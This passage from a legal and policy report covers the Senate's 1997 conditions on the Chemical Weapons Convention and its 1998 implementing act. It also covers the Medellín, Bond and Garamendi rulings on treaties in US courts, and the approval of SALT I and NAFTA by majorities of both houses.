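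This concession secured a floor vote but did not win Helms's support. Clinton said he did not expect Helms to vote for the Convention, and Helms argued against it to the end. Congress took much longer over the reorganisation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress*, the Senate passed a reorganisation bill by 51 to 49 in April 1998, after it had become caught up in disputes over abortion and United Nations dues.

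### Five conditions the Senate removed

Helms's draft resolution of ratification had 33 conditions. Negotiators led by Helms and Joseph Biden had agreed on 28 of them by 18 April, when they settled the last disputes over search warrants and tear gas (Clinton (1997)). They left the other five for the full Senate to decide. The Congressional Record (1997) has the text of each.

| Condition | What the president would have had to do |
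| --- | --- |
| 29 | Certify that Russia had ratified the Convention and was complying with it |
| 30 | Certify that all countries with offensive chemical weapons programmes, including North Korea, Iraq and China, had joined |
| 31 | Refuse inspectors from countries that supported terrorism or had broken American nonproliferation law |
| 32 | Certify that members had amended the Convention to remove Article X, on help with chemical defences, and parts of Article XI, on trade |
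| 33 | Certify that American intelligence was highly confident of detecting one ton of chemical weapons within a year |

Supporters called these "killer" conditions. Four of them would have kept Clinton from ratifying by the deadline, and perhaps for good. Condition 29 would have let Russia decide when the United States could join, and condition 30 would have given North Korea the same power. Clinton could not have met condition 33, since the resolution the Senate finally approved refers to the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor compliance. Condition 31 would have done less damage, because the Convention already lets members reject inspectors.

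Republicans held 55 seats, enough for the simple majority needed to keep all five conditions. According to the Congressional Record, the agreement that brought the Convention to the floor allowed senators to move to strike a condition but not to replace it with a milder one. A Republican who worried about Russia but wanted the Convention therefore had to vote to strike condition 29. This probably helped the Convention's supporters, who succeeded in striking all five.

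Lott waited until the last day to announce that he would vote yes. He told the Senate that military commanders believed the Convention would make American troops safer. He told reporters that he was persuaded by a letter from Clinton, which promised to withdraw from the Convention if other countries misused its language to spread poison gas technology. Condition 32 addressed much the same worry, so Lott accepted a promise in place of a condition that would have blocked ratification. Parachini thinks Lott's long silence protected him from his party's right wing, but also forced Clinton to concede more.

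All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for the Convention. It would have failed if eight of those Republicans had voted no.

### The conditions that stayed

The Convention forbids reservations. In the first condition, the Senate claimed a constitutional right to attach them anyway but did not use it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. Most of the conditions instead specified what the president had to certify, report or refuse.

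In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) said the resolution had "unusual breadth and scope". He made the certifications required before ratification the day after the vote, and the United States joined four days before the deadline. One certification concerned the Australia Group, an informal forum of about 30 countries that coordinate their export controls on chemicals. Every member had to have assured the United States, at the highest diplomatic levels, that it would keep those controls. Clinton could not have collected these assurances overnight, so his negotiators must have known in advance that they could meet the condition.

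The conditions that matter most for inspections appear in the full text published by the U.S. Senate (1997):

- **Search warrants.** If an owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime. For a challenge inspection it must get a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause and a particular description of the place and the things to be seized.
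- **Samples.** No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad.
- **Business secrets.** If an OPCW employee deliberately leaks an American company's confidential information and causes it a loss, the OPCW has 270 days to waive the employee's legal immunity. If it does not, the United States withholds half of its annual dues until the matter is resolved.
- **Money.** The United States pays no more than $25 million a year in regular dues, adjusted for inflation, unless Congress approves more.
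- **New chemicals.** When someone proposes an addition to the schedules, the president must report to the Senate on the likely effect on American industry and consult it on whether to object.

The warrant condition probably weakened the Convention less than it seems. The Fourth Amendment already protects businesses from unreasonable searches, and American courts might well have required warrants even if the Senate had not. The criminal standard could still cause trouble in a challenge inspection, because another government might have good grounds for suspicion but be unwilling to show its intelligence to an American judge.

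The Arms Control Association thought the funding conditions could backfire, because a member that falls too far behind on its dues loses its vote in the OPCW. Senators had foreseen this and argued in Condition 20 that the United States should keep its vote, because Congress's refusal to pay is beyond the executive branch's control.

In Condition 25, the Senate declared that it would consider future agreements setting militarily significant arms limits only as Article II treaties. It included a similar declaration in the New START resolution thirteen years later.

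### The 1998 statute

Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 to make chemical companies file reports and admit inspectors, because Senate consent alone did not require this.

The act makes it a federal crime for any person, including a corporation, to knowingly make, acquire, keep, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon. Offenders can go to prison for any term of years, and if someone dies, the penalty is death or life imprisonment. A "chemical weapon" includes any toxic chemical that the holder does not intend for a peaceful or other permitted purpose. The definition is broad enough that prosecutors later applied it to a private citizen, Carol Anne Bond, whose case reached the Supreme Court.

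The act also carries out the Senate's condition on warrants. A warrant must specify the documents, data and computers that inspectors may examine, the samples they may take, and the earliest start and latest end of the visit. The U.S. Code also requires it to identify the inspectors and the federal employees who go with them. Owners may withhold consent, and no facility agreement can take that right away. But the U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts relating to inspections* makes it unlawful to obstruct an inspection that the act authorises.

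Congress wrote detailed protections for trade secrets, covering chemical structures, plant designs, operating methods and sales. A company that believes an inspector has taken or leaked its secrets can sue the United States government for compensation, and the government cannot plead sovereign immunity. The company must first give a year's notice, during which the government tries to get redress through diplomacy and other means. If the company then makes a reasonable initial case, the government has to disprove it.

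If the government loses such a case, it must try to recover the money. The inspector responsible faces sanctions for at least ten years, and the government must refuse visas to the inspector and the inspector's spouse and minor children. A foreign country that knowingly encouraged the leak faces at least five years of sanctions, including a ban on arms sales, although the president may waive them. American taxpayers carry most of the financial risk of a leak, which may have made the inspections easier for companies to accept.

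The most disputed provision lets the president deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests (U.S. Code's *National security exception*). It covers private plants as well as military bases, and routine as well as challenge inspections. The president does not have to show that the threat is likely or serious.

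### More than two years without industry rules

The United States joined the Convention in April 1997, but the implementing act did not become law until 21 October 1998. Clinton put the act into effect with Executive Order 13128 on 25 June 1999. The following month, the Commerce Department was still proposing the rules that companies would follow, according to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999). So for more than two years the United States belonged to an inspection system without the rules to apply it to its own chemical industry.

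The deadline that had forced the Senate to act probably contributed to the delay. It applied to ratification but not to the statute, so supporters lost their best argument for speed once the United States had joined. The statute also needed House approval. Congress finally passed it as one division of a large spending law.

### Whether the terms weakened the Convention

Supporters of the Convention objected most to the president's power to refuse inspections and to the ban on sending samples abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), they thought the Convention depended on countries being unable to refuse challenge inspections, and feared it would become less effective if other countries copied the American law. This objection is serious because the United States wanted challenge inspections mainly to catch cheating elsewhere, and a government with something to hide could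 cite national security just as easily.

The ban on exporting samples does less harm in ordinary cases. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, acknowledges that inspectors bring their own equipment and would rarely need outside analysis. But in a disputed case, detailed tests at an OPCW-certified laboratory could be crucial to establishing whether a country had cheated. Samples from an American plant can still go to an American laboratory, but other governments may not trust the result, and Americans would feel the same about a Russian sample tested only in Russia. The article also says that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the Convention's verification measures as they stood.

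Defenders of such terms usually argue that the Senate would not have approved the Convention without them. That is probably true of the 28 conditions as a package. Dole said they had won him back, and agreement on them helped bring the Convention to the floor. With only seven votes to spare, Clinton could not have ignored them. It is much less clear that he needed every one. The condition on samples may have been an unnecessary concession, since the industry it was meant to protect had not made its support depend on it.

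The defence does not apply to the power to refuse inspections, which is not among the 28 conditions and became law eighteen months after the United States joined the Convention. The Senate Judiciary Committee added it while rewriting the implementing bill. Supporters of the Convention had hoped to change the provision when negotiators from the two houses met to settle the text, but no such meeting took place because Congress put the bill into the spending law without amendment.

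## Medellín, Bond and Garamendi: agreements in American courts

Article VI of the Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", along with federal statutes, and requires judges in every state to follow them. But American courts will not enforce many of the treaties the United States has ratified. Three Supreme Court decisions, about a murderer in Texas, a poisoning in Pennsylvania and an insurance law in California, set most of the modern rules on what legal effect an international agreement has inside the country and when Congress has to pass a law.

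### A judgment Texas did not have to obey

In 1993 José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen who had lived in the United States since preschool, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. He confessed within hours of his arrest, and a Texas court sentenced him to death. The police never told him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified, a right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States ratified in 1969. He did not object at trial or on his first appeal, and the Texas courts later held that it was too late to do so.

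Mexico sued the United States in the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague, over Medellín's case and others like it. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, were entitled to "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences, regardless of the states' rules on late claims. In February 2005 President George W. Bush stated in a memorandum that state courts would carry out the ruling. A week later his administration gave notice that the United States was leaving the Optional Protocol, the agreement that had let Mexico bring the case. Texas's highest criminal court still refused to hear Medellín's new claim.

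In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas. Everyone agreed that the United States was obliged under international law to comply with the ICJ's judgment. The dispute was over whether a Texas court had to apply that judgment as law. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, held that it did not, because the treaties behind the judgment were not self-executing and Congress had passed no statute to implement them.

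Roberts defined a self-executing treaty as one that has "automatic domestic effect as federal law upon ratification". Any other treaty still binds the United States internationally, but American courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes implementing legislation.

### How courts decide whether a treaty is self-executing

Roberts started with the text of Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions in cases to which it is a party. He read this as a promise that governments would take action later, not an instruction to their courts. The Charter's only remedy for a country that does not comply is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. If ICJ judgments automatically became American law, he argued, the United States could no longer use that veto to avoid complying. He added that Medellín's lawyers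 and supporters had not found any country whose courts treated ICJ judgments as binding.

A small difference in wording can decide whether a treaty is self-executing. In 1829 the Supreme Court refused to enforce a treaty with Spain under which certain land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed", because the phrase seemed to call for a later act of Congress. Four years later the Court considered the Spanish text, in which the grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed", and held that the same provision was self-executing, as Mulligan recounts. The Senate can also settle the question when it gives its consent. It declared in 1992 that the main articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights were not self-executing, but it had made no such declaration about the UN Charter.

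Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two others, thought a treaty's wording was poor evidence of whether it takes effect in American courts without legislation, because countries have different rules on this. In Britain, almost every treaty needs an act of Parliament to take effect in the courts. Breyer preferred to weigh several factors in each case. He also worried that the ruling could cast doubt on some 70 other American treaties with similar clauses on the ICJ. Roberts answered that under Breyer's approach senators would have to vote on a treaty without knowing what effect judges would later give it.

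In *Executing Foster v. Neilson*, Sloss (2012) calls the whole search for what the treaty makers intended "fictitious". He thinks courts should instead ask which American institutions have the authority to carry out a treaty under the Constitution and existing statutes. His criticism is convincing for old treaties like the Charter, whose negotiators had little reason to think about American courts. Roberts's approach has an advantage for new treaties, because negotiators and senators can write their intention into the text.

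### Why the president's memorandum failed

The Bush administration argued that the memorandum had made the ICJ judgment binding on Texas even if the treaties had not. Roberts called the president's reasons for complying "plainly compelling", but held that a president alone could not turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law. The president could have negotiated a self-executing treaty and won two-thirds of the senators' votes, or Congress could have passed a statute. Because the Senate had consented to treaties without direct effect, Roberts treated Bush as acting against its will, a category in which Justice Jackson had described presidential authority as at its "lowest ebb".

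A president can still try to persuade states to comply. Oklahoma's governor had commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, another of the Mexicans in the ICJ case, partly because the State Department had asked him to consider US treaty obligations. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result in *Medellín* but not with all of Roberts's reasoning, urged Texas to comply voluntarily. He noted that a review would be a small burden on the state and that Texas had caused the breach. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

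### When a later statute conflicts with a treaty

A self-executing treaty has the same rank as a federal statute. If the two conflict, American courts apply the later one, which is called the last-in-time rule. In an 1888 case the Supreme Court said the aim was to follow the "latest expression of the sovereign will". The rule works in both directions, and in 1933 the Court let a later treaty override an earlier statute. In a Heritage Foundation essay, Ramsey finds the rule consistent with the Constitution's text and sees some support for it in the founding period.

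Approving a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators present, but Congress can override its domestic effect with an ordinary statute. The United States is still bound to the other countries, so it may then be in breach of a treaty that its own courts will not apply.

The last-in-time rule does not apply to non-self-executing treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, because they do not displace existing law. If a president used the 1998 implementing act to refuse an inspection that the Convention required, an American court would almost certainly follow the act, and other members would have to pursue their complaint through diplomacy. No international agreement can override the Constitution, including the rights it gives individuals.

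### Bond and the limits of a chemical weapons law

The same 1998 act was at issue in the case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. In 2006 she learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical on Amazon. Over the next seven months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and door knob, hoping to give her a rash. Haynes usually noticed the chemicals in time, but once she burned her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

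The local police took no action, but postal inspectors installed cameras and caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and violating the chemical weapons act. Bond argued that the Constitution leaves local crimes like hers to the states, since Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the act was a "necessary and proper" means of carrying out the Convention.

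In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Bond, but only three reached the constitutional question. Roberts, writing for the other six, followed the Court's usual practice of not deciding constitutional questions when it can resolve a case on another ground. He relied on a presumption that Congress does not mean to take over the punishment of local crimes unless it gives a "clear indication" that it does.

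Roberts did not accept the act's broad definition of a chemical weapon as a clear indication that Congress meant to reach local crimes. He wrote that, under a literal reading, a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of a federal crime. He thought people would not ordinarily say that Bond had used a chemical weapon, and he listed Pennsylvania laws on assault, reckless endangerment and harassment that probably covered what she did. The government had brought few other cases under the act, and most involved terrorist plots or extremely dangerous substances.

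Justice Antonin Scalia replied that the definition was perfectly clear and covered what Bond did. He complained that Roberts had used the act's disruptive consequences to find an ambiguity that was not in the text. He wrote that, after the ruling, people who handled toxic chemicals would have to guess from the circumstances whether they were committing a serious crime. Scalia seems to have had the better argument about the text, but his reading meant he had to address a constitutional question that the majority's reading avoided.

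### Why Missouri v. Holland still stands

The constitutional question came from *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Two federal courts had struck down an earlier law protecting migratory birds, reasoning that it invaded the states' control over their natural resources. The United States then made a treaty with Britain to protect birds that flew between the United States and Canada, and Congress passed a new law to implement it. The Supreme Court upheld that law. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a treaty could deal with matters otherwise reserved to the states, and that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass the laws needed to carry it out. A treaty can therefore give Congress power it would otherwise lack. In the 1950s Senator John Bricker of Ohio led an unsuccessful effort to reverse this by constitutional amendment.

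In *Bond*, Scalia and Justice Clarence Thomas would have rejected Holmes's view of Congress's power. Scalia argued that the Constitution lets Congress help the president make treaties, for example by paying negotiators, but does not let it pass whatever laws a finished treaty requires. He warned that Holmes's reasoning left Congress "only one treaty away from acquiring a general police power". He imagined a treaty against polygamy that let Congress rewrite the states' inheritance laws.

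Thomas suggested that treaties themselves might be limited to relations with other countries, excluding purely domestic matters. Scalia joined Thomas's opinion in full and Justice Samuel Alito joined most of it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket. Alito did not join Scalia's constitutional argument, but he too would have held that the treaty power could not support Bond's prosecution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*. Ramsey points out that it is unclear where Thomas would draw the line between foreign and domestic matters.

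Legal scholars are also divided. Rosenkranz (2014) calls Scalia's opinion in *Bond v. United States* a "masterpiece" and thinks the Court should overrule *Holland*. Lawyers who had filed a brief on the other side replied in Just Security that Scalia's view conflicts with both *Holland* and a unanimous 1901 decision. They added that his reading of the Necessary and Proper Clause would cast doubt on many federal laws unrelated to treaties. The objection is serious because Congress relies on that clause to carry out nearly all its other powers.

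*Holland* remains binding because the six justices in the *Bond* majority did not reconsider it. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that a law on crimes committed abroad was a valid way to implement a treaty, although it remarked that *Holland* "might rest on shaky ground". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Congress often would not need *Holland*, because it can regulate interstate and foreign commerce without a treaty. The justices did not consider whether the commerce power covered Bond's conduct, because the appeals court had found that the government had given up that argument. A law on companies that do business across state lines would normally stand even if the Court overruled *Holland*.

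### Garamendi and agreements made by the president

An executive agreement can also displace state law, though it is harder to predict when. In 1999 California passed a law to help Holocaust victims and their families recover unpaid insurance claims. According to Claims Journal (2003), any insurer doing business in the state had to disclose details of every policy it had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945 or lose its licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Holocaust-era Insurance Claims* explains that the law also covered policies sold by related European companies.

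According to Brostoff's *High Court Strikes Down Calif. Holocaust Law* (2003), the federal government was meanwhile trying to resolve the same claims through executive agreements with Germany, Austria and France, which relied on voluntary settlement. In *American Ins. Ass'n v. Garamendi*, a brief supporting the insurers, the U.S. Department of Justice objected that California was using its regulatory power to force a resolution.

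The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the California law by five votes to four in *American Ins. Assn. v. Garamendi* (2003). The agreements did not expressly prohibit state disclosure laws, but the majority thought it was enough that California was interfering with the president's conduct of foreign policy. On a broad reading, a president could use this decision to override many state laws by making an agreement that took a different approach, without a vote in either house of Congress.

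*Medellín* makes that broad reading hard to defend. The Bush administration had cited *Garamendi* and similar cases, including *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 decision on claims against Iran. Roberts answered that these cases covered only "a narrow set of circumstances", in which presidents made agreements to settle civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or citizens. Presidents had made such agreements for 200 years and Congress had accepted the practice, but no president had ever ordered state courts to reopen final criminal judgments.

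But Roberts did not overrule *Garamendi*, and he agreed with the dissenters that it was hard to believe a president acting under a ratified treaty could never set aside state law. A new agreement on old financial claims would therefore probably still displace a conflicting state law. An agreement on a subject with no history of such agreements would be much more vulnerable to challenge unless Congress had supported it.

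The table combines these rulings with Mulligan's account of how the different kinds of agreement rank.

| Kind of agreement | Effect on a conflicting state law | Effect on a conflicting federal statute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-executing Article II treaty | Overrides it | The later of the two prevails |
| Self-executing congressional-executive agreement | Overrides it | The later of the two prevails |
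| Sole executive agreement | Can override it, most clearly when settling foreign claims | Usually gives way on subjects the Constitution assigns to Congress |
| Any non-self-executing provision | None until Congress legislates | None until Congress legislates |
| Political commitment | None | None |

### Duties on companies and states

A treaty that places duties on private companies will usually need a statute, even if its negotiators try to make it self-executing. Lower courts have held or suggested that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money, create crimes or raise taxes, because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the point directly. A treaty could promise foreign inspectors entry to a factory, but the government would probably need an act of Congress to prosecute an owner who kept them out. Courts also generally presume that even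 a self-executing treaty does not let private parties sue, so a company whose secrets leaked during an inspection might have no claim without a statute.

The House can therefore refuse to pass the laws needed to implement a treaty, even after the Senate has approved it. In 1796, Alexander Hamilton argued that the House was obliged to fund the Jay Treaty, while Representative James Madison thought the House was free to decide. No court has settled the question. Other governments have to accept the risk that the United States will ratify an agreement and then fail to carry it out at home.

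*Bond* also means that if Congress wants a duty to cover individuals and small local businesses as well as large companies, it needs to specify this clearly in the statute. A broad definition copied from a treaty may not be enough, especially when the penalties are severe and state law already covers the same conduct.

State laws remain in force unless a self-executing agreement or a federal statute displaces them, and a presidential memorandum will rarely be enough to do so. The same would apply to state AI laws under an AI agreement. Congress could avoid most of the uncertainty by listing in the implementing statute the kinds of state law it displaces.

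Congress can also decide how much effect to give the rulings of an international body. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, members must enforce certain decisions of its seabed court as if their own highest courts had made them. Stevens suggested a more cautious approach, making ICJ judgments enforceable only after a waiting period so that Congress and the president had time to step in. Congress already uses a 120-day wait of this kind for international fishery agreements.

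## SALT I and NAFTA, approved by majorities of both houses

A president can ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by statute instead of asking two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Congress approved the SALT I limits on nuclear missiles this way in 1972 and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 1993. Richard Nixon probably had enough votes for a treaty but wanted only a temporary agreement. Bill Clinton did not have enough for NAFTA, which won 61 votes in the Senate, five fewer than a treaty would have needed.

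### Two agreements with the Soviet Union

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, together known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, let each country defend only its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement froze some offensive forces for five years, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. Its text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, barred both countries from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972 and limited missiles on submarines.

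The Department of State (1972) recommended sending the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses for approval by joint resolution. It favored a joint resolution because the Interim Agreement was "limited in scope and time" and would apply only until the two countries negotiated a fuller treaty. *Presentation of the SALT Agreements to the Congress*, an options paper in the CIA's files, warned that senators might think a joint resolution inconsistent with the Senate's constitutional powers. But the Foreign Relations Committee approved both agreements unanimously in July, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*.

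### The 1961 arms control statute

Congress had already provided for both routes in the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961. The current wording, in the U.S. Code's *Policy formulation*, covers any action under that law "or any other Act" that would obligate the United States to limit its forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner". The president may take such action only through the treaty power or with "further affirmative legislation" from Congress. The word "further" suggests that a president cannot rely on an older, more general statute.

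The act does not define "militarily significant". It also leaves room for arms cuts that create no obligation. In 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that he was removing short-range nuclear weapons from naval vessels, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took similar steps. Bush had not consulted the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001). The next year the United States joined a "politically binding" limit on troop numbers in Europe, again without a Senate vote.

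A president might also argue that the act restricts only what the executive does under statutes, not agreements made on the president's own constitutional authority. That authority would be a weak basis for a major arms limit, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, maintain a navy and pay for both.

### The Jackson amendment

The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based intercontinental launchers and the United States with 1,054. The Nixon administration argued that American leads in bombers, multiple warheads and overseas bases made up for the difference. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington, replied that "technology cannot substitute for numbers", according to a press article in the Congressional Record (1972).

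Jackson proposed amending the joint resolution to ask the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to intercontinental forces "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". He had also wanted to threaten to end the Interim Agreement over Soviet missile building. He dropped that proposal, and the administration came to accept his demand for equal numbers.

| 1972 | Decision | For | Against |
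| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 August | Senate consents to the ABM Treaty | 88 | 2 |
| 18 August | House approves the Interim Agreement | 330 | 7 |
| 14 September | Senate ends debate on the Interim Agreement | 76 | 15 |
| 14 September | Senate adopts the Jackson amendment | 56 | 35 |
| 14 September | Senate approves the Interim Agreement | 88 | 2 |
| 25 September | House accepts the Senate's changes | 308 | 4 |

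The House figures come from Voteview's roll calls of 18 August and 25 September. The September Senate figures come from Voteview's roll calls on the Jackson amendment and final passage, and from the Senate's list of *Cloture Motions*. In 1972 cloture required two-thirds of the senators voting, so a determined filibuster would have made the joint resolution as hard to pass as a treaty. Approval by majorities of both houses became easier in 1975, when the Senate lowered the cloture threshold for most business to 60 votes.

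Jackson's amendment did not change the Interim Agreement, so the two governments did not have to renegotiate it. But the amendment gave him a standard for judging the next agreement. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), Krepon argues that Jackson planned this. Few senators could vote against equality, and Jackson could then judge whether a president had achieved it.

Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September, calling the process a "cooperative venture" with Congress (Nixon 1972, *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*).

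### SALT II, observed without a vote

The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, but both governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated a replacement. Jimmy Carter signed SALT II on 18 June 1979 and submitted it as a treaty. Jackson thought it fell well short of his standard. The Foreign Relations Committee nevertheless recommended approval that November, with 2 reservations and 18 other statements and understandings. The following month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to postpone considering the treaty.

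The Senate never voted on SALT II. In May 1982 Ronald Reagan said the United States would do nothing to undercut the SALT agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, a policy many members of Congress had urged on him. He abandoned it in 1986. The United States observed the unratified Threshold Test Ban Treaty for even longer. The 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and American tests stayed within that limit while the treaty awaited Senate approval, which came in 1990.

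SALT II therefore influenced American forces even though it lacked the votes for ratification. But Reagan could drop the policy without withdrawing from a treaty, and the Soviet Union had no legal assurance that he would continue it.

Congress can also stop a president from carrying out an agreement before it takes effect. From 1998 its annual defence laws barred spending on cuts to nuclear forces below the levels of START I, a 1991 arms treaty, until START II took effect. The Senate had approved START II by 87 votes to 4 in 1996, but Russia's parliament had not approved it. Many in Congress and the Clinton administration thought Russia would have more reason to approve the treaty if American cuts depended on its approval (Congressional Research Service).

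### How NAFTA passed with 61 votes

NAFTA removed most tariffs among the United States, Canada and Mexico. George H. W. Bush signed it in December 1992, and Clinton took it to Congress the following year. Both relied on "fast track", a procedure dating from 1974 and later renamed trade promotion authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) explains the legal basis. Fast track works in four steps:

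1. Congress passes a law that sets goals for the negotiations and a deadline for using the procedure.
2. The president notifies Congress and consults its committees during the talks. Some members of Congress serve as official advisers to the American delegation.
3. After signing, the president submits the agreement with a bill that both approves it and makes the necessary changes to American law.
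4. Committees have a fixed time to consider the bill. Each house then debates it for no more than 20 hours and votes yes or no, without amendments.

The ban on amendments reassures foreign governments that Congress will not rewrite a deal after they have made their final concessions. The Senate, by contrast, can attach reservations to a treaty. Congress still has some influence over a fast-track bill, since the administration usually works out its contents with the committees before submitting it.

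The House approved NAFTA by 234 votes to 200 on 17 November 1993, and the Senate approved it by 61 to 38 three days later. A treaty would have needed 66 of the 99 Senate votes cast, five more than NAFTA received, though some opponents might have voted differently under treaty rules.

NAFTA came closer to defeat in the House, where it would have failed if 17 supporters had switched. If Clinton had submitted it as a treaty, he would have needed two-thirds of the Senate and still a majority of the House, because the tariff cuts required legislation. Under fast track, a single statute approved the agreement and implemented it.

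Congress expressly approved NAFTA but not its two side agreements, on labour and the environment. Instead, it authorised American participation in the commissions those agreements created, and funding for them. Congress has often shown its approval of an agreement by funding it.

Fast track depends on House and Senate rules, which each house can change for itself. In April 2008 the House suspended the fast-track deadline for a trade agreement with Colombia, and Congress did not approve that agreement until 2011. The last general fast-track law expired in July 2021, and Congress had not renewed it by September 2025. By then the United States had made 16 comprehensive free trade agreements. Congress approved all of them by statute, and used fast track for all but the one with Jordan.

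An agreement approved by statute can also win the two-thirds Senate majority that a treaty needs. In January 2020 the Senate approved NAFTA's replacement, the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), by 89 votes to 10.

### Permission given in advance

SALT I and NAFTA were unusual because Congress voted on each finished agreement. More often, it authorises a type of agreement in advance and never votes on the individual texts. A study cited by the ALI Adviser, which publishes American Law Institute drafts, found that 88.3 percent of agreements made between 1946 and 1972 rested at least partly on statutes, while 5.5 percent rested on presidential authority alone.

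Presidents gain more from advance permission, because they do not have to find a majority for each deal. Under the 2015 trade law, for example, a president could agree to cut many existing tariffs by up to half and put the cuts into effect by proclamation. Donald Trump used this power for agreements with Japan in 2019 and the European Union in 2020, without a vote in Congress on either one.

The Atomic Energy Act sets the terms for agreements on sharing civilian nuclear technology and gives Congress time to review and object to them before they take effect. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress can no longer block an agreement authorised in this way with a resolution that bypasses the president. It must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so opponents may need two-thirds of both houses. Under fast track, by contrast, an agreement fails if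 Congress does nothing.

Presidents have made some trade deals without clear permission from Congress. The Congressional Research Service cites a scholar's count of 1,225 smaller trade agreements, some never published. In 2023 the Biden administration made an agreement with Japan on minerals for electric car batteries without submitting it to Congress. The Treasury then classified it as a "free trade agreement" so that minerals from Japan could count towards a tax credit, even though the agreement lowered no tariffs.

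Congress objected when the administration signed a binding trade agreement with Taiwan the same year. It approved the agreement by statute but declared that the president "lacks the authority to enter into binding trade agreements absent approval from Congress". The statute also required Congress to approve later agreements under the same initiative. Joe Biden signed the statute but objected to its provisions on sharing draft texts and including members of Congress in the delegation. He did not object to the requirement for approval.

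### Whether a statute can replace a treaty

Lawyers disagree about whether the president can freely choose between seeking consent from the Senate and approval from both houses, which they call "interchangeability". *Is NAFTA Constitutional?*, published by Bruce Ackerman and David Golove in 1995, defended the choice, arguing that the Constitution's meaning had changed in the 1940s, when politicians and voters blamed the two-thirds rule for keeping the United States out of the League of Nations. In 1945 the House voted for an amendment that would have let majorities of both houses approve treaties. The Senate did not pass it but accepted the new method in practice, notably when Congress approved American membership of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank by statute.

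Laurence Tribe replied the same year in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously* that a change this large required a formal amendment. The Constitution sets out one procedure for treaties, and he argued that the two-thirds requirement would be pointless if presidents could avoid it by renaming a treaty. He also saw the Senate's role as protecting the states. In 1994 he had argued that the agreement creating the World Trade Organization (WTO) needed Senate consent as a treaty. The Justice Department disagreed, and Congress approved the agreement by statute.

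Both sides can cite Article I, section 10. It bars the states from making any "Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation" but lets them make an "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents. This suggests that the framers did not regard every international agreement as a treaty, but also that they thought some agreements had to be treaties, which is hard to reconcile with complete interchangeability. The clause contains no test for telling the two apart.

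John Yoo took a middle position in *Laws as Treaties?* (2001). He accepted statutes in place of treaties for subjects the Constitution assigns to Congress, such as foreign trade, but thought treaties were still necessary for subjects outside Congress's powers and for some where its powers overlap with the president's. Arms control could be one of the overlapping subjects, since Congress decides what weapons to buy and the president commands the forces that use them.

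In *Treaties' End* (2008), Oona Hathaway argued that the United States should use statutes for nearly all the agreements it now makes as treaties. A statute gives the House a vote and lets Congress approve an agreement and write it into domestic law at the same time. A year later, she criticised broad advance permission from Congress because it lets presidents make agreements with little scrutiny. Her case for majority approval is therefore strongest when Congress votes on a finished text.

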